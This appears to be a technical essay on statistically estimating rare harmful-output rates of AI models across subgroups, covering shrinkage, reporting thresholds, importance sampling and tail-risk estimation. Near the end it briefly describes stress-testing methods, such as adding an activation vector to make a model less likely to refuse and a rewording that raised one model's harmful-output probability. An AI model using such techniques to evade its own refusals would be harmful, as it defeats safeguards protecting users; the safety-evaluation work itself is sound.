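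*Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) uses predictions both to correct each subgroup's estimate and as a reference value to pull it toward. The correction removes only the noise that the predictions explain, and the remaining noise shrinks only as people label more outputs. A subgroup's average prediction over a huge unlabelled set has almost no noise, so it would be nearly perfect if the predictions were multiaccurate, meaning right on average in every subgroup. Because they may not be, the method first computes the prediction-powered estimate and then pulls it partway toward the average prediction, using data from all the subgroups to set how far.

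For harm rates, a model judge's average is a good candidate if its mistakes don't vary much between subgroups. The regression can correct a judge that overstates harm everywhere, but not one that misses harm mainly in Swahili. The previous model's rate is another candidate, and the benchmark results support using earlier models. For a rare harm, though, that rate may be based on only two or three events. A new model can also change most in a single area, as Claude Fable 5.1 did on illegal substances. Pooling several earlier models would reduce the noise but wouldn't account for such a change.

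Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, avoid shrinking the estimates. They warn that shrinkage reduces the average error but may make the interval for any single subgroup unreliable. Kawano and colleagues' coverage figures are averages over subgroups, so they can't show whether this happens.

Emmenegger and colleagues share information about the model judge across tasks. Each of their 72 tasks compared a language model's answers to election questions under two descriptions of the user, and humans rated 40 pairs of answers per task. For each task, they used the ratings from the other 71 to learn a curve that converts judge scores into human ratings, then corrected the result with the task's own labels. This gave narrower intervals than ordinary prediction-powered inference. They also found that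 fitting λ separately to 20 to 40 labels per task made intervals too narrow. Kawano and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting one slope to all subgroups.

The approach suits an evaluator who needs a defensible interval for one subgroup and has a few dozen informative labels for it. If the harm is rare, nearly all of those labels would be "not harmful", so the subgroup's own correction would again depend on one or two events.

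### Rare harms remain untested

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested subgroup shrinkage on rare yes/no harms. Kawano and colleagues suggest that smoothing may be more valuable for rare outcomes because direct estimates of them are less precise. That is plausible, but their method would need changes first, since it treats each direct estimate as normally distributed with a known variance.

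The most serious problem is how they calculate the variance. They use each subgroup's own labels, as Persson and colleagues did, so a subgroup with no harmful outputs has a variance of zero and its estimated rate stays at zero. In the benchmark test, this affected fewer than one task type per sample, and they left those task types out of the comparison. At a rate of 20 harmful outputs per 100,000, about 82% of subgroups with 1,000 labels would have no harmful outputs.

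Dropping the empty subgroups would not be enough. In the example of 200 identical subgroups averaging two events each, those with one event would appear more precise than those with four. If the model correctly found no real differences and weighted the non-empty subgroups by their apparent precision, it would estimate every subgroup's rate at about 17 per 100,000 instead of 20.

Prediction-powered estimates of a harm rate can also be negative, which is impossible for a real rate. Suppose a model judge flags 100 of a subgroup's 100,000 outputs, and people label a random 1,000 of them and find no harm. If the judge flagged none of those 1,000, the estimate with λ = 1 is 100 per 100,000. If it flagged two of them, the estimate is −100 per 100,000.

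Herlihy et al. and Khodak et al. avoid the zero-variance problem by estimating one variance for all subgroups and dividing it by each subgroup's size. But their methods still rely on squared errors or normal distributions, and Khodak et al. found that SureMap lost its advantage on a measure with occasional very large errors.

The gamma-Poisson calculation from the actuarial section is better suited to counts, and it can use a predicted rate as its reference value. Suppose a subgroup has no harmful outputs among 10,000, and true rates vary around the reference value with a coefficient of variation of 0.5. The estimate is 13 per 100,000 if the reference value is the overall rate of 20 per 100,000, and 24 per 100,000 if it is a model judge's prediction of 60 per 100,000. With so few events, the choice of reference value can affect the estimate more than the subgroup's own labels do.

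Published work on rare outcomes has concentrated on better sampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of content that breaks its rules. The system combines random sampling guided by a machine-learning model with labels from a language model. According to Kawano and colleagues, it uses direct estimates and handles rare outcomes by taking larger samples and pooling several weeks of data.

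*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling, which draws outputs from a version of the model that produces harm more often and then reweights them to match the original. For a given query, this took 5% as many samples as ordinary repeated sampling. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) addresses cases where 2,000 attempts per model typically produce no failures, which is too few attempts to show whether fine-tuning made a model safer. It measures failures under conditions that make them common and uses the results to estimate their rate where they are rare.

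These methods could produce less noisy estimates to shrink. To test the combination convincingly, researchers would need a dataset with enough labelled outputs to establish the true rate of a rare harm in each subgroup. They could then draw small samples from it, as Kawano and colleagues did.

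## What does shrinkage do to a small subgroup that really is worse?

Most of the tests above averaged errors over all the subgroups. An evaluator looking for danger cares more about the few subgroups with the highest rates, and shrinkage understates those rates the most.

### How large the bias is

Over repeated samples, a subgroup's observed rate averages out to its true rate p, so a credibility estimate with reference value m is off on average by

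(1 − Z) × (m − p)

With the same overall rate of 20 per 100,000 and k of 5,000, a subgroup with 1,000 labelled outputs and a true rate of 200 per 100,000 has a Z of one sixth. Its estimate averages 50 per 100,000, which is 150 too low. A sample of this size contains two harmful outputs on average, but about 14% of samples contain none, and the estimate is then 17, below the overall rate. The estimate reaches 200 only if a sample contains at least eleven harmful outputs, which happens in fewer than one sample in 100,000.

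The interval from the gamma-Poisson calculation doesn't make up for the error in the estimate. The table shows what happens to subgroups with 1,000 labelled outputs, with rates per 100,000.

| True rate | Average estimate | Chance of no harmful outputs | Chance that the 95% interval contains the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 82% | over 99% |
| 60 | 27 | 55% | over 99% |
| 100 | 33 | 37% | 26% |
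| 200 | 50 | 14% | 2% |

Even so, if the assumed gamma distribution is right, these intervals contain the true rate 95% of the time on average over all subgroups. Under that distribution, only about one subgroup in 22,000 has a rate of 200 or more, so missing those rates barely lowers the average coverage. Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, shows that in general, groups near the average get more than the stated coverage, while coverage for a group far from the others can approach zero. Hoff adds that the outlying groups, such as counties with high radon levels, are likely to be of most concern.

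### Right on average or right for each subgroup

All subgroups with no harmful outputs in 1,000 get the same estimate, 17 per 100,000. If the assumed distribution is right, that is also the average of their true rates. Shrunken estimates are therefore right on average over the subgroups that share an estimate, but the true rate of any one of these subgroups may be anywhere from near zero to 200 per 100,000.

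Multicalibration gives a stronger guarantee, because an estimate that is too high for one subgroup can't offset one that is too low for another. By that standard, an estimate of 17 for a subgroup with a true rate of 200 is wrong. But enforcing it on this subgroup's 1,000 labels means reporting 200 if two outputs were harmful and zero if none were.

Making a small subgroup's point estimate less noisy means accepting that it may be biased. With Poisson counts, the subgroup's own observed rate is the only estimate that is unbiased whatever the true rates are, and the earlier sections showed how noisy it is.

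A confidence interval can draw on other groups' data and still keep its coverage for a group that differs from them. A 95% interval contains every candidate value that a test with a 5% error rate would not reject. The usual test splits the 5% equally between results that are too high and results that are too low. *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage* (Yu and Hoff, 2016) varies the split from one candidate value to the next, using the other groups' data to judge where the true value probably lies. Each test still has a 5% error rate, so coverage is exact for every group, including outliers. The intervals tend to be shorter for groups close to the others and longer for groups far away. On radon measurements from 82 Minnesota counties, they were narrower than direct intervals in 77 counties, and the direct intervals were 30% wider on average.

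However, Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020) point out in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* that if the noise variance is known, a 95% interval with guaranteed coverage for every group can be at most 15% shorter on average than the direct one. *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas* (2018) extends Yu and Hoff's method to the regression models used in small area estimation, but it also assumes that the estimates are normally distributed, and estimates based on a count of zero, one or two are not.

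### When the small subgroups are worse as a class

Medicare, the American public health insurer, ran into this problem when it published death rates after heart attacks on its Hospital Compare website. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (George, Ročková and colleagues, 2015) examined 377,615 cases at 4,289 hospitals. The median hospital had 79 patients, and about 15% of all patients died within 30 days. Medicare's model adjusted for patients' risk factors and shrank every hospital's estimated rate toward a single average, so small hospitals all came out close to average.

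George and colleagues conclude that this was a mistaken assumption. No single small hospital had enough patients to show that its estimate was wrong, but small hospitals taken together had a death rate clearly above average. The researchers let the reference value depend on a hospital's volume, its staffing and its ability to perform heart procedures. They then used six months of new data to check whether the predictions were correct in total for each type of hospital.

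Small AI subgroups may differ from large ones too. In the PRISM test, Kawano and colleagues found that user satisfaction was lowest in the subgroups with the least precise direct estimates. They warn that a badly chosen regression for the reference value reduces precision most in small subgroups, which depend on it most.

An evaluator can run the hospital check without new labels. Suppose 30 rarely used languages each have 1,000 labelled outputs and a true harm rate of 60 per 100,000. Shrinking each language's estimate toward 20 per 100,000 gives an average estimate of 27, which implies about 8 harmful outputs among the 30,000, but the judge should find about 18. The evaluator can then shrink these languages' estimates toward their joint rate instead.

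The evaluator can partly reconcile the two aims by requiring calibration for classes large enough to check and using credibility weighting only within them. This doesn't help if a single language is dangerous. With one language at 200 and the other 29 at 20, the expected total is 7.8 harmful outputs instead of 6, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

### Whose errors cancel?

Insurers have good reason to accept errors for individual groups, because premiums can still cover the claims if some groups pay too little and others too much. Denuit and colleagues note that individual departures from expected claims cancel out in a large portfolio. Hoff describes an insurer that charges the same premium to everyone who made the same number of claims this year. The insurer needs to know only the average future claim rate of those customers, not which of them are above it.

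People exposed to harmful outputs share no such fund. Overstating the risk in 199 languages doesn't help speakers of the one language where the estimate is too low. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who shrink estimates put the performance of the whole set ahead of protecting individual units. That choice is questionable in a safety report, though reasonable in a study of average accuracy.

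Unshrunken rates don't protect those speakers either. In the 14% of samples with no harmful outputs, the subgroup's own rate is zero, which is even more misleading than 17. Unshrunken rates also produce many false alarms. Among 200 ordinary subgroups with a true rate of 20 and 1,000 outputs each, about 36 will have at least one harmful output, which puts their observed rate at 100 or more. An evaluator who investigates every subgroup at 100 or above has an 86% chance of catching the dangerous one, but must also investigate those 36 ordinary ones.

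When subgroups are the same size, shrinkage doesn't change their ranking, because more harmful outputs always mean a higher estimate. The problem arises when shrunken rates are compared with a fixed safety limit. If the limit is 100 per 100,000, a subgroup needs five harmful outputs for its credibility estimate to reach the limit, and the subgroup with a true rate of 200 per 100,000 has five or more in only 5% of samples. Shrunken rates are better suited to a table of estimates than to a pass-or-fail test.

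### Shrinking outliers less

Limited translation caps how far shrinkage can move an estimate from a subgroup's observed rate. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) predicts the batting averages of 18 baseball players from their first 45 at-bats of the season. Roberto Clemente, known to be an exceptional hitter, batted .400 in those at-bats. Ordinary shrinkage predicted that he would hit .290 over the rest of the season. Keeping each estimate within 0.68 standard errors of the player's early average raised Clemente's prediction to .351, and he hit .346.

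With ordinary shrinkage, the expected squared error for one player could be as much as 4.60 times that of the player's own average. The cap reduced that maximum to 1.52 times while keeping 80% of the overall improvement. But it made the estimate worse for Thurman Munson, who started at .178 and then hit .316. The cap gave more weight to his bad start, which lowered his estimate from .244 to .218 and raised the largest error in the group.

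*Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) applies a similar cap to learning several related tasks at once. It notes that outliers reduce the overall benefit of ordinary shrinkage, so limiting their influence can also help the other groups.

Heavy-tailed models reduce shrinkage only for subgroups with unusually high counts. The gamma model gives every subgroup of the same size the same Z. *On Global-local Shrinkage Priors for Count Data* (Hamura, Irie and Sugasawa, 2019) instead gives each subgroup its own scale parameter, drawn from a distribution that allows occasional very large values. A high count is evidence that the subgroup's scale is large, and a larger scale means less shrinkage for that subgroup alone. In the paper's most heavy-tailed model, the gap between the estimate and the observed count approaches zero as the count grows. On crime data from Tokyo, the paper's models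 detected hotspots that the gamma model missed. *Inference on High-Dimensional Sparse Count Data* (2015) developed a related model for data in which nearly all rates are close to zero and a few are much higher.

Suppose subgroups follow a two-part mixture, with 99% drawn from the gamma distribution used so far and 1% from one with ten times the mean. The table compares this mixture with a cap of one standard error, which is 45 per 100,000 when calculated from the overall rate. All rates are per 100,000.

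| Harmful outputs in 1,000 | Own rate | Credibility estimate | Capped estimate | Mixture estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 1 | 100 | 33 | 55 | 35 |
| 2 | 200 | 50 | 155 | 59 |
| 4 | 400 | 83 | 355 | 210 |

The cap works badly with so few events. The expected number of harmful outputs in a subgroup with an ordinary rate is 0.2, so a single harmful output puts the subgroup 1.8 standard errors above the average. About 33 of 200 ordinary subgroups will have exactly one, and the cap raises all their estimates to 55. The mixture avoids this, but it barely changes the estimate until there are three or four harmful outputs. The subgroup with a true rate of 200 has four or more in only 14% of samples.

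*Interpreting Posterior Relative Risk Estimates in Disease-Mapping Studies* (Richardson, Thomson and colleagues, 2004) reports the same all-or-nothing pattern in simulated disease counts for 532 Yorkshire districts. Its mixture model estimated threefold risks well once a district's expected count passed about ten. With sparser data and smaller excess risks, it often shrank estimates for high-risk districts more than the standard model did. Replacing the standard model's normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one made little difference.

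Actuaries usually treat outliers, as in Perryman's split of large claims, to keep one extreme claim from distorting a group's rate, which is the opposite danger. For harm labels, the nearest equivalent would be to count a burst of near-identical jailbreaks as one event. This would keep a fluke from inflating the estimate, but it would also lower the estimated rate for a subgroup that really is worse.

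### Widening the interval

Armstrong and colleagues keep the ordinary shrunken estimate and widen its interval to allow for bias. The bias of any one estimate is unknown, but the average squared bias can be calculated from the noise and the between-group variance. Their method finds the pattern of biases with that average that would make the intervals miss most often, then makes the intervals wide enough to reach 95% coverage even under that pattern. It also excludes the most extreme patterns, based on how heavy the tails appear to be in the data, so that the intervals don't become needlessly wide.

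If the true values don't follow a normal distribution, ordinary intervals with a stated level of 95% can have an average coverage as low as 74%. If the true values do follow one, the robust intervals are at most about 11% longer than the ordinary ones, provided Z is at least 0.1. In a study of how American neighbourhoods affect children's later incomes, the robust intervals were on average 12% to 25% as long as unshrunken intervals.

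The guarantee still applies to the average over all units, so if 190 of 200 robust intervals contain the true rate, the dangerous subgroup could be among the other ten. The method also assumes that each direct estimate is roughly normal. It is a good safeguard when outcomes are common and the distribution of true rates is unknown, but it is not suited to finding one dangerous subgroup with two harmful outputs.

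### Reporting the chance that a rate is too high

An exceedance probability is the probability that a subgroup's true rate is above a chosen limit, given the data and the model. *Multi-Scale Multivariate Models for Small Area Health Survey Data*, a study of health in Chile, computes it by drawing many possible rates from the fitted model and finding the share above the limit. *Bayesian spatial modeling of measles outbreak in Texas, USA* uses it alongside each county's relative risk.

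Epidemiologists have good reason to want more than a smoothed map, because smoothing may remove true excesses. *Spatial Epidemiology* describes a map of adult leukaemia in the English West Midlands on which many of the extreme rates were in thinly populated rural areas, and smoothing removed all the extremes.

Richardson and colleagues tested a rule that flags a district when the probability that its risk is above average exceeds 80%. With their standard model, the rule flagged fewer than 10% of ordinary districts. It almost always detected threefold risks when the expected count was at least 5, even though the smoothed estimate was typically about half the true risk. It detected at least 75% of twofold risks at expected counts of 10 to 20, but needed an expected count of about 50 to detect half of the 1.5-fold risks in isolated districts. At 20 harmful outputs per 100,000, an expected count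 of 5 requires 25,000 labelled outputs per subgroup, 10 to 20 requires 50,000 to 100,000, and 50 requires 250,000.

With a CV of 1, the probability that a subgroup's rate exceeds a limit L equals the probability that a Poisson count with mean L × (k + n) is at most the number of harmful outputs found. For the subgroup with 1,000 outputs and a limit of 100 per 100,000, that mean is 0.001 × 6,000, or 6.

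| Harmful outputs in 1,000 | Credibility estimate per 100,000 | Chance that the rate exceeds 20 | Chance that it exceeds 100 | Chance that it exceeds 100, mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 30% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 33 | 66% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 50 | 88% | 6% | 11% |
| 4 | 83 | 99% | 29% | 64% |

Richardson and colleagues' rule flags a subgroup with two harmful outputs, even though the subgroup's estimated rate is only 50. In 59% of samples, the rule would catch the subgroup with a true rate of 200. It would also flag three or four of 200 ordinary subgroups. This is a much better tradeoff than investigating every subgroup with one harmful output, unless investigations take very few resources.

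A high chance of exceeding the average doesn't mean that the rate is dangerous, so an evaluator with a safety limit should use the probability that the rate exceeds that limit. If missing a dangerous subgroup is r times as bad as a false alarm, investigating is worthwhile when this probability is above 1/(1 + r). With r = 20 the cutoff is 4.8%, so two harmful outputs are enough under either model. The probability depends on the assumed shape of the distribution at high rates, where there are the fewest data, and the mixture nearly doubles it for two harmful outputs. It therefore makes sense to show the result under more than one model.

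Under the gamma model, one harmful output would justify an investigation only if a miss were at least 57 times as bad as a false alarm. With no harmful outputs, a miss would have to be about 400 times as bad, and at that ratio the evaluator would investigate every subgroup of this size. In the 14% of samples where the dangerous subgroup produces no harmful outputs, its labels look the same as a safe subgroup's, so the evaluator needs more labels or a more informative reference value to tell them apart.

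## How many harmful outputs must be seen before a subgroup's rate can be reported?

Statistical agencies face this question whenever a cell in a published table is based on few cases. The US National Center for Health Statistics uses fixed rules, partly because its large reports often have no room for an interval beside each figure.

### The official rules

For death rates the minimum used to be 20 events. Kochanek and colleagues explain that from the 1989 data onward the agency printed an asterisk in place of any rate based on fewer than 20 deaths, a limit they call "somewhat arbitrary". Its health-care surveys had a "30/30 rule", which suppressed rates based on fewer than 30 sampled cases and flagged those with a relative standard error above 30%. Parker, Talih and colleagues (2023), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts*, replaced these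 with one standard:

- The rate must rest on at least 10 events.
- Its 95% confidence interval must be no wider than 160% of the rate.

For complex surveys, the effective number of events must also be at least 10. This is the number of events divided by the design effect, which is how many times larger the variance is than in a simple random sample. Suppose 40 harmful outputs come from rewordings of a few jailbreaks, and this clustering multiplies the variance by five. The effective number is then 8, so the agency would suppress the rate.

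With independent labels, the width test adds nothing to the minimum event count, because ten events give a relative width of 136% and even eight would pass. A limit on relative standard error would also be equivalent to a minimum count, since that error is 1/√D, where D is the number of events. It is 32% for ten events and 22% for twenty. The rules differ only when labels are clustered or weighted.

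A harm rate is also a proportion, and the agency has a separate standard for proportions. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, require a denominator of at least 30 and then look mainly at the absolute width of the interval. If the interval is no more than five percentage points wide, one event is enough to report the proportion. One harmful output in 1,000 has an interval from 0.003% to 0.56%, so the agency could print it as 0.1%, but would suppress it as a rate of 100 per 100,000. Even one harmful output in 110 would pass. The rates standard is the better model for rare harms because five points, a small error for the share of adults who are overweight, is 250 times a harm rate of 20 per 100,000.

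The proportions standard treats zero events more sensibly. A statistician reviews the estimate, because seeing no events can be informative, whereas the rates standard suppresses the estimate no matter how large the denominator is.

### What the thresholds cost

The table shows the sample size each threshold requires at a harm rate of 20 per 100,000. The intervals are for an observed rate of exactly 20 per 100,000.

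| Harmful outputs | Relative standard error | 95% interval per 100,000 | Labels per subgroup | Labels for 200 subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 2 to 72 | 10,000 | 2 million |
| 10 | 32% | 10 to 37 | 50,000 | 10 million |
| 20 | 22% | 12 to 31 | 100,000 | 20 million |
| 100 | 10% | 16 to 24 | 500,000 | 100 million |

The actuaries' 1,082-claim standard would take more than a billion labels.

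These are expected counts, and a real sample may fall short. A subgroup with 50,000 labels has a 54% chance of containing at least ten harmful outputs. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 71,000 labels per subgroup, and about 20 of the 200 subgroups would still miss the threshold.

Ten events seems a reasonable minimum for reporting a subgroup's own rate, because the interval then runs from about half the observed rate to nearly double it. Two subgroups with about ten events each can be compared only coarsely, because their observed rates must differ by a factor of roughly 2.4 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

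### What an asterisk hides

Reporting a subgroup's rate only after a minimum number of harmful outputs biases the reported rates upward, because it favors subgroups that had more harmful outputs by chance. Suppose 200 subgroups each have 40,000 labels and a true rate of 20 per 100,000, so the expected number of harmful outputs in each is eight. If the minimum is ten, about 57 subgroups will reach it by chance, and their observed rates will average 29 per 100,000. A reader who sees only those rates will overestimate the system's rate of harm by nearly half.

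The rule also hides results that matter. A subgroup with three harmful outputs in 1,000 would get an asterisk, although a subgroup with an average rate would produce at least three in only about one of every 870 such samples. A subgroup with no harmful outputs in a million would also get an asterisk, although the rule of three puts its true rate below 0.3 per 100,000.

The health agency lets its analysts print an unreliable estimate in a short, focused report if they can justify it and add a footnote. For harm rates, it makes sense to go further and always publish the count, the exposure and an upper bound, and to use the ten-event minimum only to decide whether to print the rate.

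An upper bound on the rate is often enough to make a decision. For example, a developer may want to show that a subgroup's rate is below 100 per 100,000. If 10,000 labels include four or fewer harmful outputs, the one-sided 95% upper bound is below that limit. A subgroup with a true rate of 20 per 100,000 has a 95% chance of meeting this condition. At that rate, it would take 50,000 labels, five times as many, to expect ten harmful outputs.

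### Publishing a shrunken rate instead

Shrinkage is appealing when a raw rate is too unreliable to report, but the agency's 2023 standard gives no thresholds for most model-based estimates. In *Reliable event rates for disease mapping*, Quick and Song (2023) propose a definition of reliability that covers both raw and model-based rates. They observe that analysts turn to models because raw rates for small areas rarely meet any of the usual criteria, but that popular models can outweigh the data and smooth the rates too much.

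Applying the ten-event rule to a shrunken estimate shows the danger. In the gamma-Poisson model, the relative standard deviation of the true rate, given the labels, is

1 / √(1/CV² + D)

where D is the number of harmful outputs and CV is the relative spread of true rates between subgroups. The assumption about the spread therefore counts as 1/CV² extra events. With a CV of 0.3 it counts as eleven, so a subgroup with no labels at all would pass.

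One remedy is to also require a Z of at least one half, which takes 1/CV² expected harmful outputs. For a subgroup with an average rate, at least five of the ten events must then come from the labels. Shrinkage can therefore reduce the minimum from ten harmful outputs to five, but only if CV is about 0.45. At a rate of 20 per 100,000, five harmful outputs require 25,000 labels per subgroup, or 5 million for 200 subgroups. With a CV of 1, the assumption counts as one event and the labels must supply the other nine.

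An evaluator can still publish shrunken rates that fail this test if readers can see how much of each rate comes from the labels. The table uses the earlier example, with an overall rate of 20 per 100,000, a CV of 1 and k = 5,000. Rates are per 100,000, the reference value is 20 in every row, and a dash replaces any rate based on fewer than ten events.

| Labelled outputs | Harmful | Own rate | 95% upper bound | Z | Shrunken rate |
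|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | – | 300 | 0.17 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 2 | – | 63 | 0.67 | 20 |
| 20,000 | 12 | 60 | 97 | 0.80 | 52 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | – | 0.3 | 0.995 | 0.1 |

In the top row, the labels alone are consistent with a rate of up to 300, so the reassuring 17 comes almost entirely from the reference value. The raw counts are also worth printing because other people can use them to pool several months of results or repeat the calculation with a different k.

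### Looking at 200 subgroups at once

Official guidance covers comparing two rates at a time. When either rate is based on fewer than 100 deaths, Kochanek and colleagues call the difference significant if the two 95% intervals don't overlap. They note that this test is conservative, but it doesn't correct for searching 200 subgroups and testing the most extreme one.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so 5% across 200 subgroups becomes 0.025% for each. In the example of 200 identical subgroups with two expected harmful outputs each, an uncorrected one-sided test at the 5% level flags any subgroup with six or more harmful outputs and produces about three false flags. The correction raises the threshold to nine, which reduces the chance of any false flag to less than 5%. But a subgroup with three times the ordinary rate then has only a 15% chance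 of being flagged, compared with 55% without the correction.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of flagged subgroups that are false alarms, and its threshold loosens as more subgroups look unusual. With that limit set at 10%, it would flag three subgroups with eight harmful outputs each, whereas Bonferroni would flag none.

Upper bounds must also account for the number of subgroups. To claim with 95% overall confidence that the rates in all 200 subgroups are below a limit, a developer must replace the 3 in the rule of three with 8.3, because −ln(0.05/200) is about 8.3. The developer who needed 10,000 labels to show that one subgroup's rate was below 100 per 100,000 would need about 25,000 per subgroup to show this for all 200 with the same overall confidence.

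Exceedance probabilities from a shrinkage model already take the other subgroups into account. If the model is right, three flagged subgroups with probabilities of 90%, 70% and 60% should include 0.8 false alarms on average.

A second round of labelling avoids much of the trade-off. The evaluator can use the lenient cutoff of six, which will flag about four subgroups, and label 50,000 fresh outputs for each. An ordinary subgroup should then have about 10 harmful outputs, and one with triple the rate should have about 30, which is an easy difference to see. This takes 200,000 more labels, compared with 8 million to bring every subgroup up to 50,000. The evaluator must base the conclusion on the fresh labels alone, because the first batch was used to choose those subgroups.

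### Sampling where harm is likely

Most labels in a random sample go to harmless outputs. Importance sampling selects likely harmful outputs more often, then corrects for this by weighting each sampled output by one over its chance of selection. The estimate remains unbiased as long as every output had a known, nonzero chance of selection.

Suppose a subgroup has a million outputs, of which 200 are harmful, and a classifier flags 10,000 outputs, including 100 of the harmful ones. The evaluator labels 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged outputs. Each flagged output in the sample represents 2 outputs, and each unflagged one represents 198. The 5,000 flagged outputs should include about 50 harmful ones, compared with about two in a simple random sample of 10,000.

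Yet the estimate's relative standard error is still 71%, the same as in the simple random sample, because nearly all the error comes from the 100 harmful outputs that the classifier missed. About 60% of the time, the unflagged sample contains none of them, and the estimate is about 10 per 100,000, half the true rate. Its calculated standard error is then a misleadingly small 14%, and it would easily pass a rule based on the raw count of harmful outputs.

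If the classifier caught 95% of the harmful outputs instead, the relative standard error would fall to 24%, about the same as with 17 events in a random sample. The gain from targeted sampling depends on the share of harmful outputs the classifier misses.

An evaluator who finds no harmful outputs in the unflagged part should therefore put a separate upper bound on the number it contains. If 5,000 of the 990,000 unflagged outputs are labeled and none is harmful, the rule of three gives an upper bound of nearly 600 harmful outputs. That many would raise the subgroup's rate to about 70 per 100,000.

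### Pinterest's daily sample

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain how Pinterest's estimates use such sampling. Every day for over a year, the company has estimated the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy. The chance of drawing an item is proportional to

views × (risk score + ε)

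The risk score comes from the company's safety models, and the small constant ε keeps every item eligible. If p is an item's chance of selection on each draw, the estimate is

Σ (views of violating items / p) / Σ (views / p)

where both sums run over the sample. The risk score affects only which items are drawn. The language model's label alone decides whether an item counts as a violation.

The same sample can be used to estimate rates for many segments. For each sampled item, the system stores the number of views from each segment, such as a country or a part of the site. To estimate one country's rate, it applies the same formula to that country's views alone. If logs give the country's exact total views, the system estimates only the violating views. The same approach would work for overlapping subgroups of AI outputs, since one output can count toward its language, its topic and its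 user type. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, so the number of views would drop out of the formula.

In three policy areas, sampling by risk score as well as views raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 over sampling by views alone. In a simulation, using the score raised that share from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by 46%, about as much as labeling 3.4 times as many items would. When Dobi and colleagues relied more heavily on the score by raising it to the fourth power, a fifth of the sample was violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

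The system tracks this problem with the effective sample size:

(Σ a)² / Σ a²

where a is an item's views divided by p. It equals the number of labels when all the weights are equal and falls as they become more uneven. In the simulation it was 43% of the number of labels with the plain score and about 1% with the fourth power.

But effective sample size does not always reflect a loss of precision. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated risk score much less accurate, the estimates stayed unbiased and the interval widened by 63%, but the effective sample size hardly changed. In the two-part example above, the effective sample size is also about the same, 5,100, whether the classifier catches 50% or 95% of the harm. Pinterest therefore also monitors the number of violating items. For a reporting rule, an evaluator could apply the effective sample size formula to the harmful outputs alone.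 If 50 of them have a weight of 2 and one has a weight of 198, the effective number of events is 2.3, far below ten.

If sampling increased the share of harmful outputs tenfold and the weights were fairly even, 5,000 labels would supply ten harmful outputs in a subgroup with a rate of 20 per 100,000. Covering 200 subgroups would then take a million labels instead of 10 million, and Pinterest's system processes more than a million items a day. The evaluator would have to draw from each subgroup separately, because a single sample of all traffic would contain few outputs from the smallest subgroups. The classifier must also work in every subgroup, and one trained mostly on English may miss much of the harm in Swahili.

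### Estimating the chance of a rare output

Pinterest's method chooses among outputs that already exist. Other methods make a model produce rare outputs more often, or infer their probability without observing them.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful output. The researchers make the model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations. They then weight each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. To keep these weights from becoming extreme, they can switch back to the original model after the opening tokens. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

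A subgroup's harm rate is the average of these probabilities over its prompts, so the method could help estimate that rate if the prompts were a random sample of the subgroup's traffic. How much it would help depends on how harm is spread across prompts. If every prompt had a 0.02% chance of a harmful answer, an accurate estimate for one prompt would give the rate for the whole subgroup. If one prompt in 5,000 always led to harm and the rest never did, the evaluator would still have to find the harmful prompts, and sampling each prompt repeatedly would be wasteful.

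The paper's results suggest that the probability of a harmful output varies enormously between prompts. Rewording one request, without any jailbreak, raised the estimated probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. Because prompts differ this much and the weighted estimate is unbiased for any number of samples, it would be better to draw a few altered outputs from each of many prompts than hundreds from a few. The researchers tested only small, fixed sets of prompts and left ordinary traffic to future work. They also needed access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack.

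Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate the probability that a random input will make a model rank a particular token first. They break the rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, five successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, have a combined probability of one in 100,000. At each step they keep the activations that come closest to producing the token, copy them and vary the copies. Working with activations avoids searching through text, but some of the activations may not correspond to any real input.

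They tested models of one to four layers on probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, using more than 4 billion random inputs to establish the true values. Even then, the rarest tokens had only about four expected occurrences, for a relative standard error of 48%. Methods that searched through text often returned zero. The new method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but an older one that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily. These methods can't yet supply a subgroup harm rate, because harm seldom depends on one token and the test inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens. Parulekar and Liu's scoring rule may be useful sooner, for comparing shrinkage methods on rare harms. It treats the same percentage error about equally at different rates, can penalise underestimates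 more heavily and remains finite when an estimate is zero.

Anthropic's forecasting method extrapolates from a set of test prompts to larger numbers of prompts. The researchers estimate each test prompt's probability p of producing a given behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is roughly a linear function of that score. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict the highest p among, for example, 90,000 prompts. In their main tests on requests for dangerous information, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time.

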